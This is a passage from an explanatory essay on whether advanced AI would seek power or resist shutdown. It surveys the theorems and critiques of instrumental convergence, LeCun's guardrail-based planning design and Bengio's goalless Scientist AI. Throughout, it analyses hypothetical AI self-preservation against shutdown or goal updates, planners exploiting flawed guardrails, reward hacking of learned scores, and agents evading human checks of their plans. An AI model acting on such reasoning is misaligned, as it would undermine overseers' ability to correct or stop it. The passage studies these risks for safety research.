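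Turner and colleagues started with an arbitrary goal and shuffled its scores among the states, so they didn't need to assume that goals follow any particular distribution. Suppose the scores are 10, 6, 3 and 1. They can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the 10 in only six of them. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on. So even if the original goal made shutdown best, most of its shuffled versions don't.

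"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves a general result about shutdown for an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future. It applies when shutdown is a single state with no way out and the agent can settle in other states instead. For any goal, at least as many of the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states favour ending up elsewhere as favour shutdown. Pac-Man is one of the paper's examples. If you keep the rules but replace the scoring with something arbitrary, it is still usually best to avoid the ghosts, because a dead player is stuck on the "game over" screen and a living one can reach thousands of other situations.

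Their definition of power also contains nothing about ruling over anyone. It measures how well an agent could do from a given situation, averaged over many possible goals:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. V* is the total reward from the best possible plan, R(s) is the reward for the agent's current situation, and E is the average over goals. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A situation where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other situation has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random draws averages 2/3. An agent with more options can expect to do better, whatever its goal.

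### Nobody picks goals out of a hat

The three-quarters figure in the robot example assumes that all four end states are equally likely to be best. If designers managed to make shutdown the best outcome for 99 robots out of 100, staying on would be best for only one. They wouldn't want exactly that, since a robot that preferred to be off would never do any work. They want a robot that works until someone decides to turn it off, and then lets them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AI designers usually try to specify a good objective, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

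Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this objection most forcefully. He imagines that he can help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reassigning his values would make him prefer a crime, but he is no more dangerous. We can predict a system's behaviour by counting reassigned goals only if its training could easily have produced those goals.

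Thorstad is right about this, so the three-quarters figure should not be read as a forecast. The remaining question is how precisely training can set a goal, and the evidence is mixed. He describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. He doubts that a modern language model would make such a crude mistake. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons.

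His test is good evidence that a model can understand what people mean by an instruction. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do when a task is going badly and a forbidden shortcut is available, because even people describe their principles more reliably than they follow them. Researchers have since gathered more direct evidence by testing whether models resist being stopped in the middle of a task.

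The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Thorstad suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In the household example, suppose engineers give the robot ten permanent sleep modes in place of one off state. There are now 13 end states, and staying on is best for only three goals in 13. If the reasoning holds, engineers could make most robots safe by adding sleep modes. If it doesn't, because any intelligent robot would see that the ten modes are practically the same, then we can't predict much by counting end states. Thorstad has found a real weakness in the counting, but it doesn't affect Russell's robot, which has reason to avoid every sleep mode because none of them gets the coffee.

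Another objection is that Turner and colleagues proved their results for optimal policies, meaning plans that no other plan could beat, in a finite world that the agent can observe completely. They concede that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to the policies that real systems learn. A system doesn't need the best possible plan to predict that being switched off would interrupt its work, so the objection makes the result less certain but doesn't remove the reason behind it. The objection is stronger for systems that don't pursue goals consistently.

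### How much of the convergence survives

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* used decision theory to check Bostrom's list, asking which choices an agent would tend to favour if its desires were chosen at random. For a one-off choice between two actions, he found no tendency, because random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. In other cases, he found biases towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards actions that leave more choices for later. He found no general bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that these biases at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would probably end in catastrophe.

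Gallow and Turner agree more than this suggests. The household robot stays on because that leaves it three choices instead of none, which is the bias towards later choices that Gallow describes. But as Thorstad points out in discussing Gallow's work, a wish to keep options open needn't lead a machine to disempower people. Disempowering them could even reduce its options, because it would have fewer people left to interact with.

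The bias towards keeping one's desires matters for LeCun's plan to correct mistakes by updating the objective. A machine that wants to make paperclips will make fewer of them if someone changes its goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this reasoning in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal isn't thereby being irrational about means and ends, because it no longer has the goal it is neglecting. They may be right about what rationality demands, but their argument is less reassuring about a machine that still has its old goal when an engineer comes to change it, because the machine can then work out that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

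Other critics question whether the usefulness of power would lead to catastrophe. Thorstad separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says money would help him with many things, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs with nation-states, which may seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version of the argument depends on an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support the conclusion that AI would be dangerous.

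Tarsney, replying to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, examines how much of the original idea is true. He treats an agent's power as the range of outcomes it can bring about, including the probabilities it can give them. If one situation offers all the possibilities of another and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, because a surviving agent can do nothing and get roughly the same outcome as if it had been destroyed. If the extra possibilities extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose that situation and will even run some risk to get it.

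But most real choices give an agent some options and take away others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases there is no general answer to which choice gives more power. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have two offers. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that dreads one outcome (scored 0) and likes the rest equally (scored 1) has an expected score of 1 from the first offer and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome has an expected score of 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which offer an agent will take without knowing its goal.

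The uncertainty shrinks as the available power grows. The ability to bring about almost anything with near certainty would serve almost any goal, so Tarsney expects most agents of the kind he models to find it tempting, unless they can already expect to do well without it or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great. Seeking power may be too dangerous for an AI with many rivals of similar strength, much as Zador said about retaliation. But an AI with little to fear from retaliation would have less reason to hold back. The case for not worrying is therefore stronger for less capable AIs than for the superintelligence accelerationists hope to build.

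Tarsney doesn't claim to have shown that advanced AI is catastrophically risky. He assumes an agent that consistently maximises expected value, and he leaves open whether real AIs' goals will resemble random ones. But he says a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

### What "no drive to dominate" rules out

Zador and LeCun give good reasons not to expect a machine that enjoys ruling people, resents its makers or fights for status. A machine with such drives would keep gathering power even when it had no further use for it. Without them, a machine that has delivered the coffee has no reason to guard its off switch, as LeCun said, at least if its task really ends there. But many tasks have no end point. An AI told to maximise a fund's profits, for example, would always have a use for more money and more time in operation.

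An AI without a drive for power could still seek it as a means to something else, just as a property developer might buy up a street without wanting to dominate the neighbours. Tarsney notes that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. In a group of friends who all accept whatever pizza anyone suggests, each has complete power over the order. But when two agents want different things and neither gives way, one can get what it wants only if the other can't prevent it.

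The argument from evolution also gives some reason to worry. If natural selection gave people their urge to dominate, it also gave them much of their sympathy, which is part of why Thorstad stays out of banks. A machine that never evolved would start without either the urge or the sympathy. Language models complicate this because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who did evolve. That writing is full of ambition, rivalry and people who refuse to give up power, as well as the kindness and moral argument that enabled GPT-4o to explain what is wrong with giving everyone tumours.

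Unlike an instinct, an instrumental goal disappears when it stops being useful. If a machine's objective gave it nothing to gain by avoiding shutdown, it would have no reason to resist and no urge that people would have to suppress. But that safety would depend on people getting the objective right.

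## How would LeCun's objective-driven design keep an AI under control?

In 2019, LeCun told Russell that competent engineers would build safeguards into a machine's objective, but he said little about the machine itself. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) proposed an AI that learns mostly by watching, predicts the results of its actions, and uses those predictions to plan. He called it a position paper and said that almost none of its ideas were new. He spent most of it on how a machine could learn to predict, and mentioned safety guardrails only in passing. He made most of his case that the design is safe in later talks.

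### The parts of the machine

LeCun often points out that a ten-year-old can learn in minutes to clear a dinner table, a task that is very hard for robots. Suppose engineers use his design to build a robot for this job. Its perception module uses camera images to estimate the state of the world, including where the plates and glasses are and whether a child is reaching for one. It ignores the pattern on the tablecloth.

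The world model predicts which state would follow from an action, such as whether the top plate would slide off if the robot lifted six at once. LeCun considers this the hardest part to build, because the world is only partly predictable and the model has to allow for several possible futures. His solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which turns the present scene into a compact summary and predicts the summary of the next scene. The summaries leave out details that don't matter, such as the flicker of the candles, which a program that predicts video pixel by pixel would have to predict. A JEPA learns from unlabelled video. Because a network could predict perfectly by giving every scene the same summary, the training also favours summaries that carry a lot of information.

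Two modules then score the states. The intrinsic cost gives each state a number that LeCun calls its energy and describes as the machine's level of discomfort. Engineers write this part by hand, and he says that neither learning nor outside interference may change it. The cost might be high when a motor is overheating, the battery is low or someone nearby is in pain. The other module, the critic, learns to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later. A short-term memory stores past states with their costs, and the critic adjusts itself to shrink the squared error

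(IC(later state) − TC(present state))²

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the critic's prediction. If tall stacks of plates have tended to end up on the floor, the critic will give a tall stack a high cost while it is still standing. The full cost of a state s is C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s), and each half is a weighted sum of simpler terms, such as one for the battery and one for other people's pain.

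The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest cost. The configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand and sets the weights in the cost. When the robot moves from clearing the table to loading the dishwasher, the configurator changes which terms count most. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of his proposal, and he leaves open how it would learn to break a big task into smaller ones.

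### How the machine plans

Faced with something new, the robot goes through these steps:

1. Perception estimates the current state, s[0].
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action.
4. The cost module scores every predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the robot repeats steps 3 and 4 until it finds no cheaper plan.
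6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, looks at what has happened, and starts again.

Engineers have used predictions in this way since the 1950s and call the method model-predictive control. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its costs, which control engineers traditionally write as equations. A chess engine also searches ahead and scores what it finds, but it has the exact rules of chess, while the robot has only a learned approximation of what happens in dining rooms.

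With guardrails included, the planner chooses the actions a[0], a[1], …, a[T−1] that

minimise C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

subject to Gₖ(s[t]) ≤ Lₖ for every guardrail k and every step t,

where s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).

Pred is the world model's prediction. Gₖ measures some kind of harm, such as how hard the robot's arm would press against a person, and Lₖ is the highest value the guardrail allows.

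In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) explained that the task objective measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal, while the guardrails apply to every state on the way there. So the robot can't throw the plates over the guests' heads, even if the plates would land unbroken in the sink.

The lecture slides show guardrails as extra costs, which the planner minimises together with the cost of the task. This is equivalent to the formula above if a guardrail's cost is infinite beyond the limit. If the cost is high but finite, a large enough gain on the task can outweigh it, as with the penalty for Russell's coffee robot. Engineers who want a rule that the planner never breaks for a gain on the task have to write it as a strict limit.

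### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

In the same lecture, LeCun said that AI systems should be controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning." He was contrasting his design with language models, which produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies make these models safer largely by fine-tuning them, which means training them further so that good answers become more likely. A request unlike anything in that training may still get a bad answer.

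Similarly, a haulage firm can train its drivers not to speed, or it can fit its lorries with speed limiters. Training usually works, but a limiter works even when the driver is running late. LeCun's guardrails are meant to work like speed limiters. The actor may produce a dangerous plan, but the planner checks every plan against the guardrails before the robot moves, however unusual the request.

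LeCun also argues that a language model can't be made reliable. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and n at 500, that is less than 1%. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. A model that notices a wrong step and goes back violates the second assumption. In a debate reported by The Decoder, the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown pointed out that current models solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data. LeCun's 2024 slides had listed maths among the things such models are bad at. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what language models can achieve.

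His point about control is stronger. A language model can choose each token without predicting what an action will do and checking that prediction against a limit. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports him saying in April that the whole industry is talking about agents, yet almost none of these systems can predict the outcome of their actions. He called this a very bad way to act and said it might be dangerous. Many of his opponents would agree with this complaint about the agents companies now sell.

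Even LeCun's own design leaves a gap in the guarantee. Planning is slow, and the robot has a single world model, so it can plan only one complex task at a time. LeCun therefore gives it a second way to act. After planning a task, the robot trains a separate network to imitate the actions the planner chose. Like a habit, this network can then go straight from perception to action, without using the world model or the costs. A robot that has learned to swing round quickly from table to sink could therefore do so even when a toddler is standing behind it. Engineers could check habits against the guardrails too, but they would lose some of the speed that makes habits useful.

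LeCun compares making AI safe with making aircraft safe. Engineers made jet engines reliable by building, testing and correcting them, without first proving that they could carry people across an ocean, and he expects the same of AI. The comparison is fair for most machines, including the robot that clears the table. But engineers learned much of what they know about aviation safety from crashes, after which investigators could ground the remaining aircraft. A planning machine is also harder to make safe than an aircraft, because it searches through thousands of plans and may find a harmful one that its safety rules happen to permit.

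### An agent with drives

The machine LeCun describes would have goals. He wants to build "autonomous intelligent agents" and says that intrinsic objectives should drive their behaviour. He prefers giving a machine an objective to programming its behaviour directly, because a fixed behaviour may fail when conditions change, while a machine with an objective can adapt and still achieve it. This is almost exactly what having a goal means in the functional sense, so LeCun's machine couldn't work if Andreessen were right that code can't have goals.

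In their 2019 article, LeCun and Zador argued that AI could do without a survival instinct because it never went through natural selection. Yet in his 2022 paper, LeCun proposes that engineers write something like one into a robot by hand. He suggests terms for "pain", "hunger" and "instinctive fears", which would measure things such as excessive force, low power and dangerous heat. This is sensible, since a robot that ignores its battery will run out of power during a task. But if engineers add these drives, the fact that AI didn't evolve is no longer a reason to expect it to lack them.

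He also says such machines will inevitably have something like emotions. Pain or pleasure would correspond to the intrinsic cost at the present moment, and fear or elation to the critic's prediction of future cost. In the debate with Brown, he defined emotions as the "anticipation of outcomes". He is describing the function of emotions, and he declines to speculate about whether his architecture could be conscious.

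LeCun's claim that AI will have only the goals people build in needs some qualification too. In his lecture, he uses the example of planning a trip from his office at New York University to Paris. The top level of the planner tries to reduce the distance to Paris. That gives the level below a new objective, to reduce the distance to the airport, and the next level down has to get him to the street to find a taxi. Nobody gave the planner the goal of reaching the airport. It produced that goal because getting to the airport helps him get to Paris, which makes it an instrumental goal. A machine designed this way has to produce such goals constantly to be useful, and the guardrails are meant to block the bad ones.

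The critic is another source of goals that nobody wrote, because it learns its costs from experience and may learn the wrong ones. If the robot's worst spills have all happened when children were at the table, the critic may learn to assign a high cost to children being present, and the robot may wait until they have left the room. The robot would then be pursuing a goal the engineers never asked for, even though the intrinsic cost they wrote is unchanged.

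### A harmful plan that passes the check

In an invented example, a burst pipe has flooded a hotel's ballroom, and the manager tells an AI to dry it out as soon as possible. The AI plans the way LeCun describes, and each hour a plan takes adds 1 to its cost. A guardrail rejects any plan with more than a 1% predicted chance of seriously harming someone. The AI finds two plans.

| Plan | Hours | Predicted chance of serious harm | Real chance |
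|---|---|---|---|
| Run dehumidifiers | 30 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Run gas heaters with the doors shut | 6 | 0.4% | 20% |

The gas heaters would fill the room with carbon monoxide. But the world model learned about them from videos of building sites, where the wind carries the fumes away, so it predicts little danger. Every part works as the engineers designed it, yet both plans pass the guardrail and the planner picks the heaters because 6 is less than 30.

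Now suppose the world model is perfect, but the engineers wrote the guardrail to count only harm to people in the room where the AI is working. The AI predicts that the ballroom will be empty and that the fumes will rise into the bedrooms above. The plan still passes, and better prediction would not help, because the mistake is in the guardrail's wording.

The design therefore guarantees only that the planner will not choose a plan that it predicts will break a rule as the engineers wrote it. Whether people are safe depends on how accurate its predictions are and how well the rules capture what the engineers meant.

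A more thorough search can make this worse. Suppose there are n harmful plans faster than any safe one, and the world model has a probability e of missing the danger in each. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that the guardrail blocks all of them is (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 1%, a planner that finds ten such plans has about a 10% chance of getting at least one past the guardrail, and a planner that finds 500 has a more than 99% chance. LeCun uses the same formula against language models. It is too pessimistic here as well, since a world model that correctly predicts the danger of one gas heater will probably do so for all of them. But a guardrail that is reliable in a simple machine may not stay reliable in one that is much better at finding plans.

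LeCun's design includes some protection against this. The planner can prepare for the worst case as well as the average, so if the world model includes the possibility that the fumes will stay in the room, worst-case planning would rule out the heaters. This works only for dangers that the model can represent. The robot also checks its surroundings and replans after every few actions. If the hotel has a carbon monoxide alarm and the AI can hear it, the next plan will probably turn the heaters off. Replanning protects well against harm that builds up slowly and that sensors can detect, but it does little against sudden or hidden harm.

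### Could people read the plan first?

A hotel manager who read "gas heaters, doors shut" in an AI's plan would stop it at once. The chance to catch such plans is the main reason Ivan Vendrov gave the design a fairly favourable reading soon after LeCun's paper came out. His *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argued that the design would be much easier to understand than many other kinds of AI, because it plans explicitly and keeps its predictions in a separate module, the world model. If people can learn to read the world model's internal states, they can see what the AI is about to do and check that no step involves a catastrophe before they let it act.

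This is a real advantage over a system whose intentions, if it has any, are spread across billions of numbers. But a JEPA's predictions are summaries in a code that training produced, so somebody has to translate them. The summaries also leave things out. If the summary of the ballroom omits the air, neither the manager nor any guardrail can detect the carbon monoxide from it. A commenter under Vendrov's post worried that the world model might be a shifting mess in which nobody could reliably point to anything. The shifting is a particular problem for a guardrail that nobody is allowed to change. As the world model keeps learning, the numbers that once meant "person in the doorway" may come to mean something else, while the guardrail still responds to them as if they had their old meaning.

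Vendrov worried that a powerful enough agent could learn how people check its plans and evade those checks. He also asked whether the modules would keep to their jobs if engineers trained them together. For example, a world model is only supposed to predict, but one that always predicts disaster when a plan involves stairs in effect controls where the robot goes.

He concluded that safety work on such an AI would resemble the work on driverless cars. Engineers understand each component of a driverless car fairly well, but they still need enormous amounts of testing to find out how the components behave together on real roads. He expected the cost to rise steeply, citing a rule of thumb from computing that each extra nine of reliability, say from 99% to 99.9%, costs ten times as much. Much would then depend on how much power the people deploying the AI gave it and how carefully they checked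 its plans. So even on this favourable reading, the architecture doesn't make an AI safe unless its owners pay for the checking, and a company racing its competitors has reasons to spend less on that.

### Who can write the costs?

Steven Byrnes works full-time on how to give brain-like AI safe motivations. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he complains that LeCun left out the hardest part, which is what code should go into the intrinsic cost. LeCun offers a few phrases about hunger, curiosity and empathy, and Byrnes considers what would happen if engineers followed them.

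Byrnes begins with the selfish drives, which he expects to lead to instrumental convergence. If an AI is built to avoid a low battery and works out that people might not recharge it, it has a reason to charm them or, better still, to get into a position where it can recharge without asking. He says the same of pain and curiosity. Engineers could remove some of these drives, but he thinks an AI may need curiosity to learn at all, and an ordinary goal such as designing a better solar cell raises the same problem.

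The paper's kinder drives are supposed to counterbalance these. LeCun suggests that the machine's cost could be low when it sees joy in people nearby or receives their praise, and high when it sees their pain. LeCun doesn't say how to do this, so Byrnes tries to fill in the details. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is happy, is praising the robot or is in pain. Engineers then train a network to predict these ratings, freeze it and install it in the intrinsic cost.

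Byrnes then looks for situations that would score well. One is a room full of people strapped to beds, on drips of morphine and heroin, delirious enough to keep thanking the machine. They look happy, offer praise and aren't in pain. He doesn't predict that an AI would do exactly this, but he sees no strong reason to think it would avoid everything of the kind. The AI might also discover that a film with certain strange textures makes the frozen network give absurdly high scores. It might then play the film over and over, and object when someone tries to turn it off.

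Networks often make errors on inputs unlike their training data. The frozen network has to score scenes that no person has rated, and the critic has to score plans that nobody has tried. Because the planner searches for low scores, it is likely to find plans that get a low score only because one of these networks made an error, just as the planner in the flooded hotel exploited errors in its world model. Engineers could penalize plans that look unfamiliar, but that would also discourage the new ideas that people want from a superintelligence.

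Byrnes anticipates the defense that LeCun was only sketching and that everything else in the paper is just as rough. He imagines a bioengineer who proposes to create a new intelligent species and gives only a few vague sentences to whether it will care about people. Nobody would treat that question as a detail to settle later. Byrnes grants that some solution exists in principle, since something in most human brains produces kindness. But he says that nobody knows how it works, and that researchers should find out before they build the rest of the AI.

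Byrnes's criticism of the kind drives is persuasive, although he had to guess at much of what he was criticising. It is weaker against guardrails, which are easier to specify than kindness. To stop a kitchen robot from moving fast with a knife when someone is within a metre, engineers need a way to recognise knives and people and to measure speed and distance. Rules like this work well for a machine that can hurt people in only a few ways, and factories already rely on them. But an AI that runs a company or designs medicines could do harm through a contract, a piece of software or a molecule, and limits on speed and distance don't cover all of those harms. A general rule against harming people would, but someone would have to write down what counts as harm, and Byrnes says nobody has solved that problem.

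Roman Leventov's reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), proposes an extra module called the Altruism Controller to fix the design. It would record how much the social and selfish drives each contribute to a plan, and learn what balance is normal for each kind of situation. For example, saving power should matter most when a robot is deciding how to move its arm, but the happiness of the people around it should usually matter more than its battery when it is planning a whole day. If selfish drives had an unusually large influence on a plan for the day, the controller would make the robot think again at a higher level or change the settings of its actor.

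The controller could catch a robot whose concern for its battery had begun to outweigh everything else. But it relies on the same scores that Byrnes distrusts. In his example of the people on drips, nearly all of the plan's appeal comes from the social drives, so the robot would look exceptionally altruistic to the controller. Leventov accepts that the controller could fail and that he offers no firm guarantee. He says that if a robot can tamper with itself, "all bets are off" for every module, including the supposedly immutable one.

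He also suggests that the critic could contain parts that judge whether a plan shows good reasoning in ethics, physics, psychology and other fields. A commenter on the post objected that they had no idea how to program this, even if only one person's opinion counted and she knew exactly what good reasoning was.

Making the intrinsic cost unchangeable creates another problem. In 2019, LeCun proposed fixing a bad objective by adding terms when bad behaviour appeared. In his 2022 paper, he says the intrinsic cost must not be open to external modification. He probably means that a running machine must be protected from drift and tampering, and that its makers can still rewrite the cost for the next version. But then the robot, like the paperclip machine, may have a reason to prevent the update. LeCun could add a guardrail against resisting updates, but he would again depend on its wording, which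 would have to cover hiding, stalling and persuasion as well as force.

The configurator raises a similar difficulty because it sets the weights on the terms of the intrinsic cost. It could disable a guardrail by setting its weight to zero, without changing the guardrail itself. LeCun recognizes this problem in his only remark about guardrails in the paper, where he says the machine's basic drives might become difficult to control if the configurator could adjust the intrinsic cost in complex ways. The obvious solution is to give the configurator no control over the guardrails, as the formula with strict limits does.

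### What exists so far

Engineers have built parts of the design. While LeCun was at Meta, his colleagues developed a series of JEPA models, first for still images and then for video. V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. Robot arms in two laboratories the model had never seen then used it to pick up objects and put them down. The planner tried out movements in the world model and chose those the model predicted would bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal.

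This is a working version of the task half of LeCun's formula, and it shows that a machine can plan with a world model it learned largely by watching. It is much weaker evidence about guardrails, because the objective was to match a picture and an arm moving a cup has few chances to find a loophole in a rule.

A proper test of guardrails would need a planner good enough to find plans that its designers hadn't thought of. Researchers would give it tasks in which the quickest route breaks a rule, and count how often it did real harm while predicting none. They would let it search for longer and see whether the count went up. If the count stayed flat, LeCun would have good evidence that his guardrails keep working as machines become more capable. The 2022 paper couldn't provide that evidence, because it proposed a system that nobody had built. LeCun wrote that it would probably take many years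 to work out all the obstacles, and that some might have no solution within the design.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to pursue the idea at his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), a name he was already using for his research at Meta. Observer reported in June 2026 that AMI Labs had raised $1.03 billion in March at a valuation of $3.5 billion, the largest seed round by a European start-up to date. Its investors include Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Eric Schmidt. LeCun is executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, who co-founded the health AI company Nabla, is chief executive. The company plans to work on industrial process control, automation, wearable devices, robotics and health care.

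A factory, for example, would be a good place to test guardrails. It has sensors everywhere and can go wrong in a limited number of ways, and its engineers can often say in numbers what must never happen. Success there would be real progress, but it wouldn't show that anyone could write the limits for a machine that is free to act anywhere.

At Brown, LeCun said that within five years people might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, other companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on language models, which don't have his guardrails. In the debate with Brown, he said that AI becomes dangerous only once it is autonomous, and that language models pose no existential threat for now because they can't really plan. His reassurance about superintelligence therefore depends both on his design and on a forecast that language models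 won't get there first. If they do, or if agents built on them do, the first superintelligence will lack the protection he thinks it needs.

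## Could a superhuman AI be useful with no goals at all?

LeCun gives his machine objectives because he thinks it would be useless without them. Other researchers have tried to design an AI that could answer the hardest questions in science without pursuing any goals. If such a design works, a superintelligence could be a tool in the strict sense, and the slogan that AI will want nothing would be true of at least one machine that somebody could build.

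### A planner that stops before acting

The Singularity Institute was a charity that warned about superintelligent AI. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

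Karnofsky divided the work of such programs into two steps. First, the program calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. In the second step, a tool shows the user that action and explains what would probably follow from it, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the two steps, they can write the second one either way, so he expected that even a superhuman planner could run as a tool.

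He added that describing such a program as wanting something would be a category error. Andreessen used the same phrase eleven years later about all AI, whereas Karnofsky had applied it only to programs that leave the action to a person. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% if someone switched on a superhuman agent, even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goal.

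In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Institute, classed the proposal as a "planning Oracle". Karnofsky had already argued against that comparison, because the oracles he had read about were agents locked in a box, while his tool would have no motive to escape.

The summary a tool shows its user is a harder problem. Anyone can check a driving route, but a plan to cure a disease might have thousands of steps, with side effects nobody thought to ask about, and the tool has to leave most of them out. If it omits one that the user would have minded, the user will approve the plan without knowing what it does. Karnofsky accepted that a tool could misread a question and rank the wrong option first. But he saw no reason for it to deceive anyone, and that alone would be a large improvement on a machine that did have one.

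*Tools want to become agents* points to another difficulty. Suppose a charity asks a tool for the best way to vaccinate a region with its existing money and staff. The AI itself may be better at organising deliveries than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may begin with giving it access to the charity's bank account and email. The tool has no wish to be free, and the charity can refuse, but refusing means vaccinating fewer people.

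### Many services in place of one agent

*Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes spreading superhuman ability across many AI services, each with a bounded task. To build a bridge, for example, one service might survey the river, another draw up designs and a third check them for faults. Each would finish its job and stop. People could get new abilities by using AI to develop new services, so they would never need a single machine that does everything and pursues its own plans for years.

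Unlike Karnofsky's tool, a service may act, as driving software does. Drexler relied on limits to its task, time and resources. This resembles how companies already work, and it avoids the open-ended objectives that worried Russell. But to save time, a construction firm could connect the services so that each one's output starts the next, and let the chain order steel and hire crews. The chain would then steer towards a finished bridge, even though no single service did.

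Drexler didn't claim that agents were harmless or that nobody would build them. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he said the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". The same commentary suggests that anyone who can build well-behaved AI, whether or not it contains tools, could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned agent. It doesn't treat this as an argument against research on tools, since the danger seems to exist whatever people build.

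### How the Scientist AI would work

Bengio has taken the idea of a goalless AI furthest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a system they call Scientist AI. They argue that an AI needs three things to escape human control: intelligence, the ability to act, and a preference for some outcomes over others. Their design keeps the intelligence, restricts the actions to giving answers, and tries to remove the preferences. It would work like this:

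1. A world model studies the data and proposes theories of cause and effect that could explain them, written as statements in ordinary or formal language.
2. It weights each theory by how well it fits the data and how short it is.
3. An inference machine takes a question, X, and a possible answer, Y, and estimates the probability that Y is true, taking all the theories into account.
4. A guardrail, which can be another copy of the system, estimates whether releasing the answer would do harm, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

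The weight of a theory T, given data D, is proportional to

P(D | T) × 2^(−length of T in bits)

and the probability of an answer is the weighted average

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T), summed over all theories T.

Suppose a hospital asks whether a new drug would harm patients with weak kidneys, and two theories fit the trial data equally well. In the first, the liver clears the drug and the chance of harm is 1%. In the second, the kidneys clear it and the chance is 30%. If the second theory takes one more bit to state, it gets half the weight of the first, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The weighted average is (2/3 × 1%) + (1/3 × 30%), or about 10.7%. Ordinary training might have produced a network that relied on the first theory alone and output 1%, because nothing in the data counted against that theory.

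The system has no preference about what happens, in the sense that its calculation would come out the same whether the hospital wanted to protect its patients or poison them. Bengio and his co-authors contrast the system with a chess program, which prefers winning to losing.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum. Given the data and the starting assumptions, each question has one correct answer, and more computing power should bring the network closer to it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried such methods only on specialised problems with short theories, and had not yet shown that the methods would scale up.

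### Keeping hidden goals out

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the design. It had $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A year later, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explained in detail how training could avoid two sources of hidden goals.

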